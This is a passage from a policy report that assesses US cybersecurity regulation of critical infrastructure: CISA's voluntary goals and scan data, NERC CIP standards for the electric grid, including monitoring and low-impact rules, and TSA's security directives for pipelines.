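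The goals list what an operator should fix, and CISA's scan reports show whether the fix worked. But the scans cover only the outside of a network, and only the addresses that the operator registers. A utility can't register a modem it doesn't know about, so the service would probably have missed many of the devices that attackers found in July 2026.

### The January 2025 adoption report

In a January 2025 report on adoption of the goals, CISA (2025) named health care, water, communications and government as the sectors the goals had affected most. The report analysed 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations in the scanning service over the two years to August 2024.

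The report covers six goals, none of them MFA, segmentation or asset inventory, so it can't show whether the goals led anyone to adopt those basic controls. The SANS surveys remain a better guide to that. The organisations had also chosen to enrol, so they may not be typical. Even if all 7,791 of them ran water systems, they would be about 5% of the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater providers.

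CISA's most encouraging result was a fall in the average number of exploitable services per enrolled organisation, from 12 to about 8 over two years. These services are programs open to the internet that attackers commonly abuse, such as remote desktop. But enrolment doubled from 3,874 in the same period. Multiplying the averages by the number of organisations suggests that the total number of exposed services rose from about 46,000 to 62,000.

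The higher total doesn't mean that security got worse, because the newcomers' services were presumably exposed before CISA began scanning them. It does mean that the average could have fallen without anyone fixing anything. Suppose the original members changed nothing and the newcomers arrived with four exposed services each:

| Group | Organisations | Services each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members, August 2022 | 3,874 | 12 | 46,488 |
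| Original members, August 2024 | 3,874 | 12 | 46,488 |
| Newcomers, August 2024 | 3,917 | 4 | 15,668 |
| Everyone, August 2024 | 7,791 | 8 | 62,156 |

Newcomers like these are plausible. If large organisations tended to enrol first, later members would have had fewer internet addresses and so fewer services to expose. But the average would also be eight if the original members had cut their exposed services to four each and the newcomers had arrived with 12. CISA would have to report the original members separately to distinguish the two explanations.

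### Evidence that operators fixed things

For one result, CISA did track individual organisations. Of those that had exposed services when CISA first saw them, 83% later fixed them all. This rules out the extreme version of the example, where nobody fixed anything, and is the best evidence in the report that scanning helps.

A cleared list of exposed services is weaker evidence of lasting improvement than it looks, because services also open and close in the ordinary course of business. A contractor might turn on remote desktop for a repair and turn it off a month later. If a fifth of organisations had something exposed at any given time, and each exposure lasted a few months, nearly all of them would eventually clear their lists, but the share exposed would still be a fifth.

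An earlier CISA study, with data to June 2023, found roughly that pattern. It followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had enrolled before April 2022, so newcomers could not affect the result. From the months before the goals came out to the eight months after, the share exposing remote desktop fell from 9.3% to 9.2%. The share exposing Telnet, an old, unencrypted way to log in to equipment, fell from 7.7% to 7.2%, while the share exposing SMB, which Windows computers use to share files, rose slightly. Because these are shares of organisations, they would not reflect progress by a company that closed nine out of ten of its exposed remote desktops. The eight-month follow-up was also short.

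The same group did better on flaws that attackers already exploit. The average number per organisation fell from 0.58 in April 2022 to 0.49 in October, when CISA published the goals, and to 0.30 the following June. The number was already falling before the goals were published, but the decline then sped up from about 0.015 a month to 0.024. CISA also began a programme of ransomware warnings in early 2023, and the study had no comparison group, so the faster decline can't be attributed to the goals alone.

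Operators seem to find it easier to patch a service than to close it. A patch usually leaves everyone's work unchanged, while closing remote desktop means giving the people who use it another way to connect. Modems stay attached to pumping stations for the same reason.

CISA also found that new enrollees reduced their exposure to vulnerabilities by 20% on average in their first three months. This is probably the most direct sign that the reports prompt repairs, because the reduction came soon after enrolment. However, some of these organisations may have enrolled after a scare and would have made repairs anyway. CISA could test for this by comparing new enrollees with similar operators that had not yet enrolled.

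In the adoption report, exposed services fell by 79% among private operators but rose by about 95% among state and local ones, a difference that the national average also doesn't show. If those figures are totals, and state and local enrolment roughly doubled as overall enrolment did, the average state or local operator would have been about as exposed as before. Enrolment growth doesn't explain the private fall as easily, because adding members can't reduce a total. A few large companies closing thousands of services could account for much of the fall.

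The split matters for water because most of the towns attacked in July own their systems. It also matches the gap CISA describes in version 2.0 between larger utilities that use the goals and smaller organisations that struggle to put them into practice.

### Grants and free help

The adoption gap is partly due to a shortage of money and staff, which a list of goals can't provide. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, and required states to pass at least 80% of it to local governments. Split evenly among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, that would have given each one about $9,000. This would pay to secure the two wells and leave perhaps $4,000 for everything else the town needed. A one-time grant is also better suited to buying a modem than to paying someone every month to monitor the network.

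Some of the newest help comes from outside government. In August 2026, the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a collective of volunteer hackers, launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security firms to give rural utilities free intrusion detection and advice. By 20 November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

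A firm that watches the network can call the operator when something changes at night, which neither the goals nor the scans can do. The number of states the centre has reached does not show how many of the country's utilities it protects. Intrusion detection also depends on where the firm puts its sensors. A sensor on the plant's network would not detect an intruder who reaches a remote PLC through the PLC's own modem, so the advice may be more useful at first than the monitoring.

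### Federal policy in 2026

The White House has continued to rely on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to strengthen the defence of civilian federal systems and help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. Where appropriate, the tools may include "covered frontier models", the AI models that the National Security Agency (NSA) judges to have advanced hacking abilities.

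A model like that could help the lone operator of a small plant by comparing a PLC's program with a backup or drafting firewall rules, work that would otherwise have to wait for the integrator. The operator would still have to find the modem and get the council to pay for a new one. CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, so utilities can decline the tools.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to users in order of priority. This should help operators that can install patches, but it would do little for the water equipment whose flaws have no fix, or for a PLC that anyone can reach without a password.

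The executive order asks the budget office to look for existing money for grants to applicants developing AI tools that find vulnerabilities, so a town that wants a gateway would not qualify. The order does not mention segmentation, MFA or inventories, and it depends on the funds Congress provides. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, another law firm's summary, notes that the administration still prefers voluntary measures to mandates.

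CISA's capacity to carry out its part is in doubt. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Scanning is largely automatic and can continue with fewer people, but the regional advisers who help utilities work through the goals are harder to replace. In autumn 2026 the White House set up a task force on AI security without CISA. Geller reported the omission in October (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026) and reported in November that experts were warning the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA already has thousands of operators enrolled in its scanning service.

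CISA released a new strategic plan in October. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, reports that the plan emphasizes supply chains and mentions AI only briefly. CISA promises guidance on dependence on third parties, which could help utilities manage their integrators. A utility could write that guidance into its next contract, but it would have little power to insist on it if only one integrator is within driving distance.

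In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described the administration's work as a coordinated effort across the whole government. For most water utilities and factories, that effort still consists of advice and services they can refuse.

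## NERC CIP, the audited standards for the electric grid

Companies and public bodies that run parts of the high-voltage grid have to adopt security measures that water utilities can turn down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, regional auditors check compliance, and violations can bring fines. NERC began as a voluntary body after the Northeast blackout of 1965, and its CIP standards became mandatory in 2008. There are now 14, from CIP-002 to CIP-015. In June 2025, about 1,673 US organisations had to follow them.

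### From statute to standard

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, divides responsibility for grid reliability standards between an industry body, NERC, and a federal regulator, FERC. FERC chose NERC in 2006 to write and enforce the standards, and each one becomes binding only if FERC finds it fair and in the public interest. FERC can't write a standard itself, but it can send a draft back or order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, even if the industry would prefer not to have one.

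Drafting starts with a written request that describes a gap. Volunteers from utilities, equipment vendors and consultancies write a draft, and anyone with a legitimate interest in the grid's reliability can comment on it. Registered voters must then approve it by a two-thirds majority, weighted so that one group, such as large utilities, can't outvote the rest. In the ballot on the newest CIP standard, 251 organisations voted and approval reached 87%, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC's board then adopts the standard and asks FERC to approve it.

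The companies that must obey the standards therefore write them and vote on them. *Regulating Cybersecurity*, an article on the version FERC approved in 2013, describes this model as unusual and notes that some critics considered the rules beyond repair. The main argument for the model is that utility engineers know what a change might break. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 people who write, apply or audit the standards, or advise utilities on them. One interviewee said that if compliance cost too much, owners might close the small generators that restart the grid after a blackout, which would make the grid less reliable.

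### Audits and fines

Six regional organisations do most of the checking on NERC's behalf. Their auditors visit sites and interview staff, and they rely on the company's own records to decide whether it complied. Companies also report their own violations between audits. The regional organisation proposes a penalty, and FERC can review it.

Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Actual fines are much smaller. In the best-known case, NERC announced a $10 million penalty in January 2019 for 127 violations. It withheld the company's name, but news outlets identified it as Duke Energy. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, and the total equalled roughly three and a half hours of Duke's average revenue that year.

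The case still seems to have mattered to other utilities. One of the 22 people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said it "definitely got the industry's attention". Seventeen considered fines essential, and 12 thought current penalties did not deter enough. Several added that small utilities worry about fines more than large ones do, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want if large utilities can do the most damage.

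Outsiders can no longer learn from cases like Duke's. In October 2019 trade associations argued that publishing violations could help attackers choose targets. Staff at FERC and NERC agreed and now treat penalty notices as confidential, Utility Dive reported. Naming a company years after it has fixed its weaknesses seems less dangerous than publishing a list of unrepaired ones, which an attacker could use. Secrecy also leaves customers and state commissions unable to tell which utilities break the rules.

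### High, medium and low impact

CIP-002 requires companies to give the computers that support the bulk electric system (roughly, power lines of 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power plants) one of three ratings, based on the harm an attacker could cause through them. The ratings determine how much a company has to do.

High-impact systems are in the control centres that direct large parts of the grid. Medium-impact systems include those at smaller control centres, at 500-kilovolt substations, and at plants where one shared system could affect 1,500 megawatts of generation. All other systems, which are the majority, are low impact. The three basic controls apply as follows.

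| Control | High and medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | List every system, review the list at least every 15 months, and record each device's software, open ports and patches | List the sites, but not the devices in them |
| Segmentation | Put networked systems inside a defined perimeter and block all traffic across it unless a rule allows it | Allow only the traffic that the company considers necessary |
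| MFA | Required for people who log in remotely, through an intermediate computer and an encrypted connection | Not required |

Operators must also check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes every 35 days. The MFA requirement covers medium-impact systems only if a computer outside the perimeter can reach them over a network, which leaves out some isolated substations.

The requirements for low-impact systems are less demanding than CISA's voluntary goals, which include a device inventory and MFA, but they prohibit the worst practices. If a low-impact substation had a PLC that anyone on the internet could reach, like those attacked in July 2026, its owner would have to explain to an auditor why access from the entire internet was necessary, which no water utility has to do.

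NERC recently extended its low-impact rules to cover vendors' remote access. The new version, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026), a notice from one of the regional organisations. A company must now know when a vendor is connected, be able to cut the connection, and look for malicious traffic on it. This would help with the contractors who maintain equipment for many small sites, although the company still doesn't have to list that equipment.

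Some older equipment can't meet the stricter requirements. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 updated standards that make it easier to run control software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. In the same order, FERC reduced the paperwork for companies that need a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control, and told NERC to keep these substitutes consistent.

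### Monitoring inside the perimeter, from 2023 to 2031

Until recently the CIP standards concentrated on the edge of the network. An intruder who got past the perimeter, or arrived inside software from a trusted supplier, could move between devices with little chance of detection. FERC ordered monitoring inside the network in response to the SolarWinds hack, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Orders Internal Cyber Monitoring in Response to SolarWinds Hack*. In that attack, which became public in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network management software.

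On 19 January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring inside the network. According to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), a company has to learn what its normal traffic looks like, detect unauthorised devices, connections and software, and keep logs that an intruder can't easily erase. In a substation, for instance, the monitoring might show an engineering workstation sending a new program to a controller at three in the morning, when no work is scheduled.

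NERC submitted CIP-015-1 in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later. About 400 of the 1,636 companies then subject to CIP would have to comply, since the standard leaves out low-impact systems. But FERC also found that the standard covered too little, because it applied only inside the perimeter and left out the systems that guard it, such as firewalls, login gateways and the servers that control door badges. An attacker who takes over a login gateway can enter the perimeter as a trusted user.

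The utilities' trade associations objected to the extension. They expected problems with budgets, suppliers and staffing, and warned that additional monitoring would produce so many false alarms that staff would start to ignore them. They also proposed studying whether attackers targeted these systems. FERC thought the evidence was already sufficient. NERC's report for 2024 described three cyber incidents involving the high-voltage grid, two of which were attempts to compromise access systems outside the perimeter. FERC replied that companies could limit false alarms by setting their own alert thresholds.

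NERC was already working on 82 other FERC directives and had asked for at least 12 months to revise the standard. FERC gave it 12 months, and NERC finished two months early.

| Step | CIP-015-1, inside the perimeter | CIP-015-2, adding the systems that guard it |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders NERC to act | 19 January 2023 | 26 June 2025 |
| NERC submits the standard | 24 June 2024 | 1 July 2026 |
| FERC approves it | 26 June 2025 | 10 August 2026 |
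| Control centres must comply | 1 October 2028 | 1 October 2029 |
| All other covered sites must comply | 1 October 2030 | 1 October 2031 |

According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), CIP-015-2 will replace the earlier version in October 2029 but keep the 2030 compliance date for monitoring inside the perimeter at the remaining sites.

NERC took 17 months to write CIP-015-1, and FERC took 12 to approve it. Control centres then have 39 months to install the monitoring it requires, longer than drafting and approval took together. Drafting and approving CIP-015-2 took under 14 months, but the last sites have more than five years to comply. Faster drafting would therefore save less time than a shorter installation period.

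Utilities do need some of that time. One person in the interview study thought that even a willing company could not finish the work in a year, because money and staff are limited. Still, Dragos, which sells monitoring, found adequate monitoring in 46% of the industrial networks it assessed. Its customers may be better prepared than most, but many had evidently done the work without a legal deadline.

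By mid-2027 anyone may be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. Control centres would then still have more than a year until their first monitoring deadline, and the last substations more than four years. Utilities can install monitoring earlier, but those that wait will rely mostly on their perimeter defences in the meantime.

### An attack on many small sites at once

The impact ratings depend largely on what one site or system could do to the grid. For example, 20 solar farms that can each produce 100 megawatts are all rated low impact, even if their owners use the same maintenance contractor. An intruder who got into the controls of all 20 and switched them off together on a sunny afternoon would cut 2,000 megawatts from the grid, more than the 1,500 that would put a single plant's shared control system in the medium category.

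In its 2019 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that FERC had no assurance that its threshold for mandatory compliance dealt adequately with a coordinated attack on dispersed targets. An attack on 5 March 2019 had already shown that small sites were reachable. For about ten hours, it repeatedly knocked out firewalls at a low-impact control centre and several small generation sites in the western United States. Each outage lasted less than five minutes, and generation continued normally, according to Crowell & Moring's *NERC Issues "Lesson Learned" From a Cyberattack on an Electricity Control Center*.

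A later, larger attack hit wind and solar sites in Europe in December 2025. Dragos attributes it to a group it calls Electrum, which it also holds responsible for Ukraine's 2016 power cut. Dragos describes it as the first large-scale coordinated attack on this kind of small, scattered generation.

NERC published a review of the low-impact rules in October 2022 and submitted CIP-003-11 two years later. FERC approved it on 19 March 2026. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), the standard adds three protections for low-impact systems:

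- Companies must authenticate remote users before letting them in.
- They must protect passwords and other login information while it travels over the network.
- They must detect malicious communications to or between low-impact sites that outside computers can reach, whereas the current version covers only vendors' connections.

In the solar example, the most obvious route, logging in with the contractor's stolen password, might still work because CIP-003-11 requires authentication but not MFA. Detection could then alert the owners, but they would have to react before the intruder switched off the farms. Protecting passwords in transit would help if the intruder had planned to steal one by listening to the network.

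Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, made a related objection. Haddad wanted FERC to send the draft back because it required companies to detect an intruder but not to respond. He also asked for regional centres where small utilities could share security staff. Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and mandatory segmentation or a compensating control. FERC replied that low-impact companies already need an incident response plan and that NERC was working on better guidance. It declined Haddad's suggestion of a federal task force on small utilities because it was outside the rule's scope.

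Haddad's concern seems justified, especially for small companies. One auditor and implementer told Sahin and colleagues that a good portion of utilities have nobody watching alerts around the clock. Such a company may not begin to follow its response plan until someone arrives in the morning.

FERC estimated that CIP-003-11 would cost a small company about $34,000, including about $15,000 for paperwork over the first three years. Companies do not have to comply yet. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives 1 July 2029 as Ontario's enforcement date. Ontario's date for another standard, CIP-015-1, matches the US date, so US companies can probably expect CIP-003-11 to be enforced on the same day as in Ontario, which would be ten years after GAO's warning.

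### Old rules and new threats

Critics have long complained about how slowly the standards take effect. Michael Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, told FERC in a 2020 complaint that a supplier security standard was still not in force almost four years after FERC had ordered it (Mabee 2020). In July 2025, FERC closed an inquiry into possible gaps in the standards, citing work that included CIP-003-11, which was still unapproved (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2025).

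Drafting is slow partly because the drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and a team of 20 may struggle to find a day when enough members can meet. One interviewee suspected that utilities send the employees they can most easily spare.

A detailed rule can also become outdated before NERC revises it. CIP-007 requires passwords of at least eight characters from at least three types, such as capitals, numbers and symbols. Security specialists now generally prefer long, simple phrases. One auditor told Sahin and colleagues that a utility that switched to plain phrases would break the rule. Sixteen of the 22 people interviewed said that detailed requirements could lead to insecure practices if NERC did not update them often enough.

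### Equipment outside the rules

The largest gap is in the statute itself, since Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution, so neither NERC nor FERC can extend the CIP standards to them. In 2005 Congress was concerned with the wider grid, which an attack on one town's distribution network would rarely threaten, even if it left residents without power. State commissions can set their own rules for the utilities they regulate, as Pennsylvania has proposed to do, but their authority over town-owned and cooperative utilities is often limited.

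In the parts of the grid that the standards cover, companies have a reason to keep their impact ratings low. A person who had served on drafting teams told Sahin and colleagues that some members from low-impact utilities attended "just to make sure that lows do not get included in a standard". An older commentary in Power Magazine on the physical security standard CIP-014 warned that the threat of large fines could lead companies to designate as few assets as possible.

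How much harm this does depends on how a company avoids the higher rating. If a plant has four 500-megawatt units on one shared control network, the network is medium impact because an intruder could affect 2,000 megawatts. If the owner splits it into two networks with two units each, an intruder in either one could affect no more than 1,000 megawatts, and both are low impact. The plant no longer has to use MFA or keep a list of its devices. But splitting networks is one of the controls the rules are meant to encourage, and an intruder who gets into one network can now reach only half the plant.

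Other ways of avoiding the standards are less useful. Early versions mostly covered devices that communicated over modern networks, which gave utilities a reason to keep older serial connections. These connections are harder to attack from the internet, but staff lose the ability to monitor the equipment remotely and have to drive out to it more often. The current rules still require less of a utility at a substation that outside computers can't reach, which is a sensible incentive as long as the utility can run the substation without the connection.

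Companies that vote on the rules could also vote to protect themselves. In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue that the original case for self-regulation no longer holds. That case relied on utilities having the same interests as the public, at a time when regulated monopolies produced nearly all electricity. The paper is mainly about the change in how the country generates power, and cybersecurity is a smaller part of it. But competing generators have more reason than a monopoly to resist costs that their rivals might avoid.

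CIP-003-11 is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Low-impact utilities had good reason to oppose it, but the industry's associations supported it, perhaps because they feared that FERC would otherwise order something stricter. The companies accepted new duties, though not MFA.

### Paperwork and security

Companies complain most about the paperwork for audits. All 22 people interviewed by Sahin and colleagues said that collecting evidence for an audit takes a lot of time. One described a company that spent about 2,000 hours on it, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Sixteen said that some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought that the effort exceeded its value to security. Some utilities hold mock audits, in which a colleague plays an unfriendly auditor.

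Every 35 days, NERC CIP requires a utility to check whether its suppliers have issued security patches for its covered systems and to record that it did so. Many suppliers don't say which of their updates concern security, so someone has to work out which ones do. A person who had drafted, applied and audited the standards called this probably the biggest waste of time in them. If the utility misses one patch among thousands, it has a violation to report.

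Some of this work serves a security purpose even if it feels clerical, because a record of each device's software serves as an asset inventory. The wasted effort is in proving to an auditor, months later, that someone looked at the records on the right day.

The interview study also has limits. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts, one of the researchers works for Dragos, and most participants had applied the standards and therefore prepared for audits. Participants were also asked what was difficult, yet all 22 said that the standards gave the sector a baseline of security.

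### What research and violation data show

*Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, a project page from Stanford's CISAC, lists among the main complaints about the NERC CIP standards that they are mostly a "check box" exercise. Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg set out to test this by studying how the standards had affected utilities, and published the work in the peer-reviewed journal *Science and Public Policy*. They concluded that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all, and at times may have made some worse, according to Clark-Ginsberg's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019). Sahin and colleagues summarise the study as finding better preparedness and a security baseline.

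This supports a moderate version of the criticism. Paperwork can take staff away from more useful work, and the password rule shows how a requirement can do direct harm. Neither effect seems to have cancelled the benefit of making every covered company build a perimeter and control who can log in. For *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, Ladendorff interviewed specialists in applying the standards, who reported that reliability had improved, though they may have been inclined to think well of rules that give them work. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, a critic's paper, agrees that the standards made the grid much more secure but warns that their growing problems could eventually outweigh the benefits.

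In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg also dispute the usual account of industry influence, arguing that people develop the relevant expertise while they negotiate the rules. Critics of self-regulation tend to assume that neutral experts already exist and that industry corrupts the rules by keeping them out. Few people in the early 2000s understood both hacking and power systems, so engineers, security staff and regulators had to work out together what a secure substation should look like, and each group had its own idea of what counted as a risk.

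That account explains why FERC could not simply have hired specialists to write better standards in 2008. It is a less convincing defence of today's ballot, because many more people now have this combined expertise, and a drafter who attends meetings to keep low-impact sites out of a standard contributes little to writing it.

NERC's violation data show where companies struggle to comply, but not whether the standards work. According to NERC, companies most often violate CIP-005, which covers perimeters and remote access; CIP-007, which covers patches and accounts; and CIP-010, which covers records of each device's configuration. All three require continual upkeep. For example, a utility's staff may change its firewall rules every month, and each change can leave an unrecorded opening. Companies in unregulated sectors presumably make the same mistakes, but nobody counts them.

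A company may have many violations because its security is weak, or because it looks carefully and reports what it finds. Severity is more informative than the number of violations. NERC considered about one in ten of Duke's 127 violations serious, and Duke was an extreme case. Because penalty notices are now confidential, outsiders can't check whether serious violations have become rarer at particular utilities.

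The incident reports are even harder to interpret, because the count may be incomplete. Three incidents involving the high-voltage grid in a year would be an excellent result for about 1,600 companies, but every interviewee in the interview study found the definition of a reportable incident ambiguous. Eight said that utilities hesitate to report because they distrust how regulators will respond. One said that a utility may see hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so it could report "a bunch of noises" or nothing at all.

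NERC is now considering a much larger change. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a plan to organise the standards around security objectives instead of particular hardware, partly because utilities want to use cloud services that the present rules did not anticipate. A password rule that set an objective would not have become outdated as the eight-character rule did. But objectives would leave more to the judgement of auditors, and 16 of the 22 interviewees complained that some auditors know office computers better than power plants. Small utilities may also find objectives harder to follow. Seven interviewees said that these utilities lack the staff to design their own solutions and need detailed instructions. Sahin and colleagues suggest setting objectives for everyone and publishing optional detailed steps that small utilities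 could follow to meet them.

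## TSA's emergency directives for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first cybersecurity order for pipelines on 27 May 2021, within three weeks of the attack on Colonial Pipeline. It could act that fast because Congress lets it issue such orders, called security directives, without the usual public comment. NERC and FERC took 29 months to write and approve one standard for monitoring inside utility networks.

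Until then TSA had only advised pipeline companies. Since 2003 its staff had visited company headquarters to go through a list of security questions, and companies could refuse the visit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA did not track whether companies followed its voluntary guidelines.

### How a directive works

TSA's power comes from a law that Congress passed in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and covers every mode of transport, including pipelines. If TSA's administrator determines that an order "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security", TSA can issue it without public notice or comment and without prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The order lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it.

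The board consists of the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defense and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council. Most can send a deputy. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists ten pipeline directives that TSA issued between 2021 and 2024. The board ratified all of them, taking 27 to 37 days for each. Its review gives the rest of the government a chance to block a directive, but every member works for the same president, and the deputy head of DHS, TSA's parent department, chairs the board. Pipeline companies and their customers take no part in the review.

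Ratification removes the 90-day limit, but each directive also has its own expiry date, usually a year after it takes effect. TSA then replaces it with a new version that has the same number and a new letter. The two series are Pipeline-2021-01, which covers reporting and contacts, and Pipeline-2021-02, which covers protective measures.

| Directive | Issued | Board ratified | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
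| 2021-01 | 27 May 2021 | 3 July 2021 | Required incident reports to CISA, a coordinator on call at all hours and a review of security gaps |
| 2021-02 | 19 July 2021 | 17 August 2021 | Ordered specific protective measures |
| 2021-02C | 21 July 2022 | 19 August 2022 | Replaced most of those measures with results to achieve |
| 2021-02D | 26 July 2023 | 24 August 2023 | Renewed the requirements |
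| 2021-02E | 26 July 2024 | 23 August 2024 | Clarified, among other things, who is responsible when a contractor shares the work |

For the two directives it ratified in 2024, the board also let TSA extend the expiry date without further approval. TSA may change only that date, and its administrator must notify the board and record why the threat still justifies the directive.

### Why TSA rewrote the 2021 rules

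The July 2021 directive was prescriptive, meaning TSA named the measures that companies had to install. According to the news site The Record, operators objected strongly and TSA had to give them more flexibility.

Control equipment varies so much between pipelines that one list of measures could hardly fit them all. David Pekoske, TSA's administrator at the time, accepted this when the agency announced the new version, saying in a press release, "We recognize that every company is different" (TSA, 2022).

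Skipping public comment probably made this worse. Engineers who would normally have pointed out unworkable requirements in a draft could object only after the order was binding. Railroads had a similar grievance when TSA prepared directives for them later that year. In Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress* (2021), the industry's security expert, Thomas Farmer, complained that TSA had never answered a detailed proposal the railroads sent it that summer.

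The 2022 version is a performance-based rule, which sets the required results and lets each company choose how to achieve them. TSA consulted the industry while writing it, and replaced its unpopular 2021 approach almost exactly a year after issuing it. NERC has been much slower and still has its outdated password rule. The expiry date helps TSA move faster, because it has to reopen the text every year whether or not anyone has complained.

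### What a covered company has to do

TSA decides which pipelines are critical and notifies their owners. In a filing with the White House budget office, TSA (2026) said the rules cover about 100 of the country's more than 2,200 pipeline operators. These operators carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that move by pipeline.

Each company starts by naming its critical cyber systems, the computers whose loss could disrupt the pipeline. It then writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan that explains how it will reach four results and by when:

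- The pipeline's OT can keep running safely if someone compromises the company's IT, and the other way round.
- Nobody can get into a critical system without authorisation.
- The company monitors its critical systems continuously, so that it can detect threats and correct anything abnormal.
- It installs security patches in good time, starting with those that matter most.

The segmentation goal addresses the doubt that led Colonial's managers to stop their pipeline. Suppose a pipeline's control room gets each day's shipping schedule from a server in the office. A firewall might keep an intruder in the office from sending commands to the pumps, but the pipeline would still stop if the schedule disappeared. To meet TSA's goal, the company also needs another way to get the schedule, such as a copy on the control-room side or a procedure for entering it by hand. CISA's voluntary goal, which asks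 for routers between networks, would not lead a company to look for that dependence.

A company that can't install MFA on a particular system, such as old equipment, can propose a compensating control in its plan, and TSA decides whether to accept it. The directive does not list an asset inventory among its required results, but a company can hardly name its critical systems without some kind of list, and inspectors may ask to see its asset inventory and network diagrams.

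Once TSA approves a plan, the company must carry it out. TSA says the plan gives both parties an agreed standard for inspections and removes "subjectivity from the process". In effect, the company writes its own prescriptive rule and TSA enforces it. The company must also seek TSA's approval if a change in its ownership or operations affects the plan.

An incident response plan and an assessment plan go with it. The response plan explains how the company would limit an interruption, and staff must exercise it every year. The assessment plan sets out how the company will check that its measures work, and must include a review of the network's design at least every two years. The company sends TSA its assessment results annually. TSA estimates the yearly work as follows.

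| Duty | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the implementation plan up to date | A manager and four analysts | 400 |
| Keep the incident response plan up to date | A manager | 80 |
| Write the assessment plan and annual report | Two managers | 160 |
| Keep records for inspectors | Two managers | 160 |
| Total for each company | | 800 |

At 800 hours each, 100 companies spend 80,000 hours a year, and the 21 voluntary visits that TSA still makes annually add another 231. The programme costs the industry about $7.6 million a year in staff time, or roughly $75,000 for each covered company. Eight hundred hours is less than half of one employee's working year, which is not much for companies that TSA says often employ hundreds or thousands of people.

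The estimate is rough. TSA tested it on three companies and, based on their answers, doubled its figure for record-keeping and quadrupled its figure for the assessment plan. The estimate also covers only the documents. TSA gives no figure for the firewalls, gateways and monitoring tools that the plans describe, which could easily cost more.

The flexible approach at first left companies confused about what TSA wanted and how much detail to give, so they often had to revise and resubmit the first plans they sent in between 2021 and 2023. TSA resolved this company by company, and all covered operators now have approved implementation and assessment plans. TSA issued its first order in under three weeks, but agreeing with companies on what they would do took much longer. When TSA asked for comments on this paperwork in August 2025, it received none, which suggests that most of the anger of 2021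 had passed.

### What inspectors can check

TSA expects to inspect each of the 100 companies once a year, with two inspectors spending 24 hours each. That is 4,800 hours a year, about the work of two or three full-time employees. Reading the plans takes another 3,600 hours. A covered company may operate thousands of miles of pipeline, with pumping stations in several states. The inspectors have enough time to go through records, interview staff and look at a sample of equipment, but not to test every boundary between IT and OT.

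A TSA inspector can check a company against the commitments in its own plan, for example by going straight to a particular firewall and asking to see its rules. This is an advantage over a NERC auditor, who has to apply the same detailed text to every utility. The Record reports that TSA officials also have the right to test equipment and systems. But a company with a weak plan can pass its inspection and still be easy to break into. The quality of the plans depends on TSA's reviewers, who spend an estimated 32 hours on each implementation plan and four on each assessment plan.

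TSA has struggled to staff its pipeline work before. GAO reported in December 2018 that the agency's pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 full-time positions in 2013 to one in 2014. In 2023, the department's inspector general reviewed the 2021 directives and called on TSA to improve its tracking and follow-up. TSA would address much of that criticism if it carried out all 100 inspections a year forecast in its filing, but it does not publish how many it completes.

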